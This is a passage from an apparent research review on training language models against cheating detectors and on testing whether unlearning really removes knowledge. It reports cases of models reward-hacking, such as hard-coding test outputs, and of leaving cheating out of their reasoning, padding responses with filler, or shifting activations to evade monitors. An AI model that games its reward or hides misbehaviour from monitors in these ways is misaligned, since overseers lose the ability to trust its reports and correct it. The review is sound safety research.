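The pattern was the same when the monitor read only the summary. The models also learned to leave the leak out of their chain of thought, which nobody had graded, and did so on the held-out tasks too. The burn example comes from one of these runs. Drori and colleagues (2025) had already found such spillover within the training tasks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites their study among several on obfuscation under monitor pressure.

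This could happen in two ways. The same weights produce the summary and the reasoning, so an update that makes "the leaked score" less probable in one may make it less probable in the other. The summary also depends on the reasoning, because the model generates the summary afterwards, with the reasoning as input.

Suppose a model's summary mentions the leak 80% of the time when its reasoning does, but only 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. If a summary that mentions the leak is penalised 1 point, the average penalty is 0.8 points when the reasoning mentions the leak and 0.1 when it doesn't. The update applies to the whole response, so training makes the model less likely to mention the leak in its reasoning, even though no monitor checked the reasoning.

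Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' results are consistent with both routes. They do not show that a summary penalty is as harmful as a direct one, because the penalty on summaries was stricter. They do undermine the assumption that a developer can keep the reasoning honest just by leaving it out of the reward. Most developers penalise some kinds of answer, and a model whose answers must not mention something can earn a higher reward by also not mentioning it in the reasoning beforehand.

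### What happens without a penalty

Silence at the end of a penalised run may have causes other than the penalty. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models on rewards that contradicted their instructions, and did not penalise anything the models disclosed. In one task, the prompt asked for an answer within a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and received a higher reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude. In a coding task, the reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

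The models trained on the faulty reward followed it in 87% of cases on average, while control models trained on a correct reward gave such answers 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit even though the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models' habit of reasoning about what the prompt asks for, which can persist when training changes what the models do.

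An experimenter who penalises a model's reasoning and then finds that it doesn't mention the penalised content should therefore compare that run with one trained on the task reward alone. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, whose Python, maths and theorem-translation tasks were described earlier, made this comparison. The penalty made the reasoning less useful to the monitor, but it also slowed the growth of cheating, so it partly did what a developer would want.

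The follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, gives figures for one model trained this way on the Python task. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems and wrote a correct program for 11.2%. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other programs. Because the monitor was about twice as likely to flag a program that did not cheat as one that did, a heavier penalty would only have favoured cheating further, by the arithmetic of the previous section. The model often described a general solution in its reasoning, then wrote a program that hard-coded the expected outputs. These figures describe a bad case, since the researchers picked this checkpoint because it cheated often and hid it well. They had also given the model some examples of cheating before reinforcement learning began, to make sure it would try to cheat.

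### Reasoning that stayed informative under a penalty

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also found a way to keep most of the reasoning useful while the penalty stayed in place. They added a bonus for reasoning that helps to predict the output that follows it. During training the model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and for the response with reasoning z and output o, the bonus is based on

log π(o|x,z) − log( average of π(o|x,z′) over all sixteen reasoning texts z′ )

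The left-hand term measures how probable the output is after its own reasoning, and the right-hand term measures how probable it is after a typical piece of reasoning for the same prompt. Suppose a program has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and 0.05 on average. The difference is log 10, or about 2.3. If the program is equally probable after all sixteen pieces of reasoning, the difference is zero. A model that writes the same respectable paragraph before every hard-coded program therefore gets no reward from this difference. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues divide the result by the length of the output and cap it so that it does not outweigh the task reward.

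On the Python task, the model stopped cheating during training. On the maths task, where any negative number counted as correct, cheating never became established. On the theorem task, the model still cheated at times, but much less than without the bonus. Monitor accuracy stayed high on the Python and maths tasks, but less so on the theorem task.

A language model also scored the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning how easily a person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning how completely it explained the output. Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case, including the runs in which the monitor was failing. Coverage varied much more:

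| Reward | Python | Maths | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor penalty and bonus | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On the Python and maths tasks, the penalty alone made the reasoning look more complete, as measured by coverage, but also more misleading, since the monitor's accuracy fell. A developer who checked only whether the text read well or seemed thorough would have taken this for an improvement.

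The bonus uses the model's own probabilities, so in principle, reasoning in a private code would earn as much as plain English if the model could use the code to predict its output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues looked for private codes and generally did not find them, but their main experiments used models with 7 billion weights, which may not be able to invent a good one.

A more direct approach is to reward the model whenever the monitor correctly judges whether it cheated. This requires a correct label for each training case. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used this approach as a benchmark, and their own bonus came close to its final monitor accuracy on the Python and maths tasks without needing those labels. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, MacDermott and colleagues got only limited and inconsistent gains from rewarding monitor accuracy in *Reasoning under pressure* (2025). One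 possible reason is that a yes-or-no signal gives little guidance on how the reasoning should change. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' tasks may also have been easier in this respect, since each had one obvious way to cheat.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also tested what happens when a model knows how the bonus works. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model, on graduate-level science questions with three prompts. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its reasoning texts stated the final answer at least twice. The share rose to 55.1% when the prompt mentioned that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and was 26.0% when the prompt explained the formula and how to exploit it. A language model that judged the texts found deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of them, and the researchers conclude that current models do not generally game the bonus, though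 the increase in repetition is still large. Repeating an answer hides nothing from a monitor, but it can make the reasoning a better predictor of the answer without revealing any more about how the model reached it.

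## Experiments that train against indirect and internal detectors

A model can evade a string matcher, or a monitor that reads its chain of thought, by changing its wording. Other detectors measure properties such as how early in its reasoning a model settles on an answer, or what its activations represent. Rewording seems less likely to evade these detectors, so a penalty based on them might do more to change the model's behaviour.

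### Penalising early commitment to an answer

Zhou and Tao tested this on short Python problems. The model saw one test for each problem, and two more stayed hidden. The reward depended on the visible test, so the easiest way to cheat was to hard-code its expected output. For example, if the test checked that a function turned 4 into 16, the program could always return 16. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, for 120 steps and then sampled 128 responses. They counted a response as cheating if its program passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

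A model that hard-codes the answer can settle on its program before it has reasoned about anything, and two of the three monitors looked for this. The five-cut monitor truncates the reasoning after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of its length. At each cut f, the model has to write a program immediately, four times over, and c_f is the share of these that match the program it eventually submitted. The score is a weighted average,

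ψ = Σ w_f c_f

which is 1 if the model would have written the same program at every cut. The one-cut monitor does this only at 25%. The third monitor was a probe, trained on activations from cheating and honest responses.

Zhou and Tao first checked the monitors on 256 responses, half of them cheating, from a run without any penalty. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen cheating response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The probe reached 0.775, the five-cut monitor 0.751 and the one-cut monitor 0.732. All three passed, but the passing threshold was low and the estimates were rough, with a 95% interval for the one-cut monitor of 0.628 to 0.850.

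They then trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed. The table gives the share of responses that cheated at the end of training.

| Penalty based on | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-cut monitor | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| One-cut monitor | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |

A single run without a monitor ended at 98.4%.

All six runs trained against an early-commitment monitor had a median score of zero on it, whether the model cheated in 9.4% or 93.8% of responses. The mean score was also a poor guide to how often the model cheated. Of the three one-cut runs, the one that cheated most had the lowest mean score, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the others.

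The cheating models had learned to put filler first. In one run, all 128 responses opened with a promise to read the test cases carefully, and 119 of the 120 cheating programs then hard-coded the answer. Anyone who read those programs could see the cheating, so this was obfuscation only with respect to the monitor. Honest models could also score zero, because a general solution can be written in many ways and the monitor treated two programs as the same only if their text matched apart from spacing.

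The form of the penalty also made a low score easy to reach. Zhou and Tao compared each response with seven others to the same prompt and penalised it only if it committed earlier than the group's average, with the gap measured in standard deviations. If the other seven score zero, a response that scores 0.05 therefore loses as much reward as one that scores 0.5. The penalty always favours later commitment, and it does not apply when all eight responses commit equally late.

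Three runs per monitor show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often each outcome occurs. The runs with little cheating might also have cheated more with further training, since one of the others only began cheating almost constantly around step 96. Regularisation was also weak, with a KL coefficient β of 0.0001, so it did little to keep the models near their original behaviour.

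### A probe read in the wrong place

In the three probe runs, the probe's score was near zero before the model could have learned to lower it, so these runs are not a case of learned hiding, although they look like the clearest one. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program. During training, their software instead appended a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by a fixed "Yes", and read the probe after that. At this position the score was about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step. A penalty that small makes almost no difference to the reward, so the models trained much as they would have without a monitor.

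If these runs count as unmonitored, all four unmonitored runs ended in near-constant cheating, compared with three of the six runs with an early-commitment penalty. A split this favourable to the penalties would occur by chance about one time in six, so it is unclear whether the penalties helped.

### Lie detectors that produced honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave tested a working probe. Some runs produced honest models and others produced evasive ones. Each of their 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question for an assistant, a truthful reply, and a reply that contradicts the facts. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They then trained a reward model on the labels, and trained the assistant on the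 reward model's scores.

The probe always read the original model's activations, so the assistant could not fool it by changing its own activations and had to find lies whose wording the probe missed. With GRPO, in which the assistant learns from replies it generates itself, the result depended sharply on the share of lies the probe caught. The trained assistant lied in 8% of its replies when the probe caught 95% of lies, and in most of its replies when the probe caught less than roughly 70 to 75%.

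Cundy and Gleave suggest that accurate probes worked because the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn what they had in common. This protection may not last, since a more capable reward model could learn the pattern from fewer examples. In their tests, a stronger reward model generally led to more lying at the same probe accuracy.

After evasive training, many of the undetected lies still scored well above truthful replies on the probe, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Zhou and Tao's median of zero left no such gap. They report that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also found that the outcome of training against activation monitors depends jointly on detector strength, regularisation and optimisation pressure.

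### When a penalty on activations suppresses cheating

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained, which gives the model a second way to evade the probe. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests, with ten seeds per experiment. When the probe had been trained on other datasets, the model still ended up cheating in most runs.

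To find out how the trained model got low probe scores, they ran its responses back through the original model. If the score is low there too, the wording is responsible, and if it is low only on the trained model's activations, the activations have changed. The models first found cheats that the probe already missed, and their activations shifted only after cheating had become common.

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate, because random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit. At 90% accuracy, honest work earns more on average than cheating. Cheating earns 3.5 points but loses 3 when detected, which happens 90% of the time,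 for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for a program that runs and 3 more if it is correct, which happens about 35% of the time. False alarms deduct 3 points from 10% of honest attempts, leaving an average of 1.25.

A probe trained on the right kind of cheating can do much better. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on over 130,000 labelled coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, the same model they later penalised. Their prompts permitted shortcuts. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Strong penalties cut this to between 1 and 5%, even in runs with a KL coefficient as low as Zhou and Tao's.

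With weaker penalties, the model kept cheating without evading the probe. At a penalty weight of 0.5, 81% of passing solutions were cheats, the same as with no penalty. A cheat that passed still earned a reward of at least 0.5, even if the probe gave it the highest possible score, while an honest attempt that failed earned nothing.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector that scored solutions by their words. Its AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it now usually ranked cheats as less suspicious than honest work. Cheats rose again to 46% of passing solutions, and in most of them the model had simply left out the comments. The probe, which was not used in that run's reward, flagged 96% of the cheats.

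The data used to train the probes probably explains much of the difference between Wong and colleagues' failures and Jiang and colleagues' successes. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own coding task, training against it also suppressed cheating. It worked best when they repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's examples. With new seeds, cheating stayed low, but the activations shifted about as far as they had with the probe that failed. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented this shift, though some models still learned cheats that the probe missed.

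### How a score loses its meaning

A probe's score can enter training by two routes. If s(y) is the score for response y, the gradient of the average score is

E[s(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)] + E[∇s(y)]

The first term makes high-scoring responses less likely. The second changes the weights so that the same response gets a lower score, which can happen without any change in behaviour. A developer who uses the score only as part of the reward leaves out the second term.

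In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a number puzzle where the model could open a forbidden file containing the target. Under ordinary training, it opened the file in every attempt within ten updates. Penalties based on internal scores nearly eliminated this, with or without the second term. Without the second term, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating and honest examples) stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. With it, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, even though the model had nearly stopped cheating.

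The opposite happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models against probes that detected harmful content. When the probes stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probes throughout training reduced harmful answers. The same approach made a reasoning model more honest under pressure to lie, raising its score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

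A probe can also lose accuracy when nobody trains against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding reward reduced a fixed probe's accuracy from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Some of the decline in a detector's accuracy after a penalised run may therefore be ordinary drift.

Libon and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues, both found that newly fitted probes could still detect the concept the old ones had been trained to find, so it had not disappeared from the network. This partly answers a commenter's objection to Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that developers should keep interpretability tools as a held-out test of alignment. But fitting a new probe requires correctly labelled examples. Both groups used text from existing datasets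 or from the model before training, so their results do not show that a new probe would catch a form of cheating that emerged during training.

### Checking behaviour separately

A developer who trains against a detector needs to measure the behaviour itself before treating a low score as success, as Zhou and Tao did with their hidden tests. A low score from a second detector is weaker evidence, because that detector may miss the same things as the first. Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, and its accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

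Hidden tests also have gaps. A program that hard-coded enough cases would pass Zhou and Tao's two extra tests and count as honest. Evaluations also have to check what the model does instead of misbehaving. Libon and colleagues' models gave far fewer harmful answers after training with refitted probes, but at the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many of the rest were garbled text.

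## Recovery tests on models trained to forget

Developers use unlearning when it is not enough for a model to withhold knowledge, for example because they plan to publish its weights and anyone could then retrain it. A model can reach a low training loss and reveal nothing on a benchmark while its weights still contain the knowledge. Recovery tests therefore check whether the knowledge can be recovered through brief retraining, unusual prompts or a direct reading of the model's activations.

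### What the methods train a model to do

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, which makes its text less probable. On its own this tends to damage the model's other abilities, so developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the combined objective, called gradient difference, as

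L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Both losses are the standard −log π, and α sets the weight on the retain set. The push against each token is proportional to 1 − π, so it grows as the token becomes less probable and never fades.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref, and minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

At the start, when the two models give the answer the same probability, the push is the same as in gradient ascent, but it fades as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, it has fallen to 18% of its initial strength by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as before. This helps protect other abilities, but it also means that NPO stops pushing once the answer has become improbable, whether or not the knowledge behind it has changed.

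**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works on activations. If h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, the objective is

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h_ref(retain text)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction, c sets its size and h_ref is the original model's activation. The first term pushes activations towards noise when the model reads forget-set text, and the second keeps other activations where they were.

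**Replacement training** uses the ordinary loss on false or generic answers. Deeb and Roger trained a model on sentences that each asserted one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. WHP+ takes passages about other people and inserts the name of the person the model should forget.

Replacement training rewards a model for stating something false, while training it to reply "I don't know" rewards it for not answering. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU specify no new answer, so the model writes whatever is now most probable, which may be gibberish or a confident error. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget certain people, and the model declined none of the questions about them. A developer who uses a likelihood penalty to stop a model from answering may therefore get false statements instead.

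### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In the simplest relearning test, researchers retrain a model on the answers it was trained to forget and measure how fast it relearns them. But a model with no trace of the answers would also learn them eventually, so the result is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing the model only on answers they had left out of the retraining.

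Deeb and Roger define removal with a counterfactual. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning removes the date, the weights afterwards should look the same in both worlds, apart from random variation. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they estimated it with a test.

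They applied unlearning to five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They looked for facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of separate twentieth-century events. Learning the year of one event does not help a model work out the year of another, so retraining on four groups could not teach it the fifth. The retraining could only undo something that affected all five groups, such as a general tendency to garble answers of that kind. Such a tendency would act like the gate in the toy network.

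Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. They tested the event years, general exam subjects and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and final test. They limited the unlearning so that accuracy on retained questions fell by at most 5%.

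For everything the model had learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy. This recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, far above guessing. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the event years until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

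The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and false answers were below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is close to that of a model that never learned them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test unlearning on them overstate how well the methods work on pretrained knowledge.

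A test like this is useful only if it can find knowledge that is certainly there. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning only in the second half, so the unlearning could not have removed the stored birthdays. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

The test can still miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because recovering one fact would then not recover the others. It also can't be used on skills such as coding, which do not divide into independent facts. The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same test and reports that a newer technique lowers recovery of unseen facts, even among models that had forgotten equally well before retraining.

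### Retraining on related text

Retraining can also bring back knowledge when the text looks harmless and doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model to forget Harry Potter material, then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterward. Such retraining recovered missing keywords more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

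Hu and colleagues looked for the cause using lists of common first names. They had a model memorise lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". The retrained model produced the pair for all 100 test prompts when it had occurred seven times in the original lists, for 23 when it had occurred three times, and for none when it had occurred once. The unlearning objective lowers the probability of each token given the ones before it, which can stop a model from producing "Anthony" but leave the link from "Anthony" to "Mark" intact.

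They also retrained models on general public articles related to some of the WMDP questions. A second language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining. This is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge, because the rating covered the quality of the whole answer. The unlearned model had been writing barely coherent text, so some of the gain may be restored fluency.

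In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic when retraining recovers forgotten information. They made a model forget the full names of ten authors from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the names, while the second recovered them within a few updates.

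This is hard to explain as reteaching. The published example from the first set contains the missing name, but the second set contains only other people's names. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had suppressed the name itself much less. Retraining restored the phrase, and the name then came back too. When they reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, retraining no longer brought the names back after 50 steps of unlearning. A different kind of retraining might still recover them.

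### Unusual prompts

Most users of a hosted chatbot cannot retrain it, but they can reword their questions. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the biology questions from WMDP, using translations, poems, added examples and irrelevant text.

The models might have retained the answer and only failed to give it in the requested form, a single letter from A to D. To check, Jang and colleagues scored each model twice, first on the text it generated and then on whichever of the four letters had the highest probability. If unlearning only disrupted the format, the second score should be much higher. The two scores generally moved together, so formatting failures were mostly not concealing correct answers.

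RMU is a partial exception. Only 40% of its answers had the right form, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave badly formed answers the chance score of 25%, so the overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. From that score alone, the model would seem to be close to guessing on all its answers.

The prompts raised accuracy most for ELM, a method whose models gave well-formed answers but got only about 30% of them right. Adding irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the model before unlearning. The added text contained no biology, so the knowledge must have come from the model. No other method showed a comparable rise. Four of those other methods had also reduced their models' general ability, which may partly explain why the prompts had less effect.

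RMU also withstood rewording and left the model's general ability intact. But when Deeb and Roger retrained RMU models on unrelated facts, they recovered most of the suppressed knowledge. A method can therefore withstand every rewording that researchers try and still leave the knowledge in the weights.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the network. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* explains how a fact could be present there without affecting the output. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation R by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the activation encodes the fact along a direction v for which Wv adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same however strongly the fact is encoded.

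The proof shows only that this is possible. To see whether it happens, the researchers trained a small decoder at each layer to produce answers from that layer's activations. They used 80% of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. One question was what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. Models unlearned with NPO and a simplified variant answered 2004 and 2000, but decoders reading a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. Those wrong answers are distortions by the definition used earlier. On all three benchmarks in the study, decoders recovered more than the models' outputs contained.

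The RMU result in particular differed from earlier ones. Jang and colleagues had found nothing useful when they applied simple linear probes to an RMU model, but a decoder that could write free text recovered a good deal. Noise easily upsets the ranking used to choose among four letters, so a probe's failure may reflect its own limits more than missing knowledge.

A trained decoder can also supply some knowledge from its own training. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, so a decoder may learn facts about an author from the training questions and use them on the test questions. The study mainly compares decoders with the same model's output. A decoder trained on a model that had never seen the authors would show how much of the score comes from what the decoder learned in training.

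The researchers then built the decoder into the unlearning objective. Their method, PARS, trains decoders to extract the forgotten content and trains the model to make them fail. On a benchmark of news articles, it cut a score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.9. Brief retraining on part of the forget set still raised the score to 26.8, though the other methods rose to at least 39.5. On TOFU, PARS had the same score as NPO after retraining.

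A decoder needs the forgotten answers for its own training. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sign of stored knowledge that does without them. The researchers take a question about Harry Potter, replace the name with an anonymous one, and subtract one activation from the other. The difference should reflect what the name means to the model. If the model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in similar directions, and if it does not, they should scatter. One of their measures is

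D = 2 − 2c

where c is the average cosine similarity between pairs of directions. D is 0 when they all coincide and 2 when they are at right angles on average.

Across ten models, the measure cleanly separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors. But telling a famous subject from an invented one is easier than telling suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. On unlearned models, the correlations between the geometry and successful recovery were only about 0.5 in size, and their direction depended on the attack. More scatter was associated with less recovery when the researchers put examples in the prompt, but related measures of scatter were associated with more recovery when they used adversarial strings or changed the activations directly. A developer therefore could not rely on a high or low reading to show forgetting in general. The measure is more useful for catching plain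 cases of suppression. For example, after gradient ascent, one Llama 3 model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but the geometry had hardly changed.

### Flattening the answer probabilities

Sun and colleagues proposed a definition of unlearning based on uncertainty and a method to meet it. After unlearning a fact, a model should be as unsure of it as a model trained without it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ P ln P, which reflects how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers. They contrast unlearning with obfuscation, their term for burying a fact under false ones, which is closer to what this report calls distortion. An obfuscated model shifts its probability to a few false answers but still retains the original answer, so a question that rules out the false ones may recover it.

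Their method generates hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. For a question with C options, the loss is the KL divergence from a flat distribution, which works out as

ln C − H

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new method declined 92.7% of open questions about people from Wikipedia, while WHP+ declined 9.2% and otherwise tended to invent answers. On five-option questions, the original model got 74.3% right, WHP+ 36.7% and the new method 18.9%, which is about what guessing would give. The new method's entropy was 1.61, the maximum for five options. WHP+ did even worse on yes-or-no questions, where it answered yes to every question about the forgotten people.

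This is good evidence that the new method hides facts better than false replacements do. It is weaker evidence of removal, because minimizing the loss above maximizes H, the same quantity the test measures, though the test uses different questions. A model can reach a flat distribution by losing the facts or by not using them whenever one of the names appears. Sun and colleagues themselves see no sharp boundary between unlearning and obfuscation.

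The model may also have retained some knowledge of the forgotten people. When the researchers made it answer yes or no, it said yes to 78% of true statements about them and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. Sun and colleagues attribute such leanings to reasonable guesses, such as guessing nationality from a surname. The gap could also be chance, since there were only 23 true statements. A relearning test on separate facts would help show whether any knowledge remained, but their paper does not include one.

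### Retained knowledge or fast learning

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that recovery tests can supply the knowledge they are meant to detect. Retraining and elaborate prompts both give a model new information, so a correct answer afterwards may come from the test rather than from knowledge the model retained. The paper recommends tests that add as little information as possible.

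The objection is strong against tests that retrain on the target answers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a small test model to remove a secret, and the secret returned within one to three steps of retraining. The paper concludes that the edits had not removed it, but a short secret may be quick to learn from scratch, and the original model also needed two steps to reach the same threshold. When the researchers retrained the edited model on background text that left out the secret, the secret did not return within fifty steps. A probe could still read the secret from the edited model throughout, which is better evidence that the secret was still there than the speed of its return.

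A control model helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, and raises that of a model that never saw the material from 20% to 60%. Only 10 of the 50 points can then count as a sign of retained knowledge. Several studies make this kind of comparison:

- In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models from two unlearning methods saw five forgotten examples again and reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than models retrained without it.
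- *UNO* (2025) did the same with image generators. On faces, every unlearned model regained more than the control, but on handwritten digits every one regained less.
- *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran its attacks on a language model trained only on the retain set. Retraining on the forgotten examples recovered far more than retraining on indirect substitutes. With one common training algorithm, neither the unlearned models nor the control recovered anything.

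The digits result shows that slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. If a model relearns the material more slowly than a model that never saw it, unlearning has made it resistant to learning that material, rather than simply returning it to its state before it saw the material. The last study shows that recovery may fail only because the attack was weak.

Unlearned models can also fail to regain forgotten knowledge because they no longer work properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned Llama models on WMDP material. Models with damage confined to the forgotten subject regained a lot of accuracy, 27 percentage points for RMU. Among those that regained little, general ability had often collapsed. Recovery tests therefore need to measure general ability too.

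Another control compares facts within the same model. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), which studies continual learning rather than deliberate unlearning, found that a model was faster to relearn facts it had once known than to learn matched facts it had never known. Facts the model had practised with a wrong answer showed no such advantage, so practice with the question could not explain the result. Fast relearning can therefore be evidence of earlier knowledge if there are matched facts to compare it with.

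The objection is weakest against Deeb and Roger's results, because their model never saw the tested answers during retraining, and a model that had never learned the birthdays gained little from the same procedure. Hu and colleagues' missing names are also hard to explain as new learning. The number of steps needed to relearn a fact is weak evidence on its own. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that none of the method families it reviewed matched a model retrained without the forget set.

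Controls are easy to arrange for invented birthdays but much harder for knowledge from pretraining, so Peleg and colleagues used invented people as a stand-in. Deeb and Roger's design can work without a retrained model when the knowledge divides into separate facts. A connected body of knowledge, such as a branch of biology, does not divide so neatly, and a fair comparison may need a model that was never trained on it.

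## Models that never learned the material

Recovery tests are easier to interpret alongside a model that never learned the material, which researchers can train when the networks are small. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and trained another classifier from scratch without those pictures. That classifier recognised about half of them, as did many of the unlearned classifiers. The researchers then fine-tuned every classifier on only the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% for the classifier trained from scratch, but rose to nearly 100% for many of the unlearned ones.

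A model can score above zero on material it never learned. For example, a classifier that has learned what aeroplanes look like can recognise some it has never seen. The unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved much alike on typical aeroplanes and differed noticeably only on unusual ones. Language models can also infer facts they never read, so a recovery test needs facts that are hard to guess.

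### Copying a model that never knew

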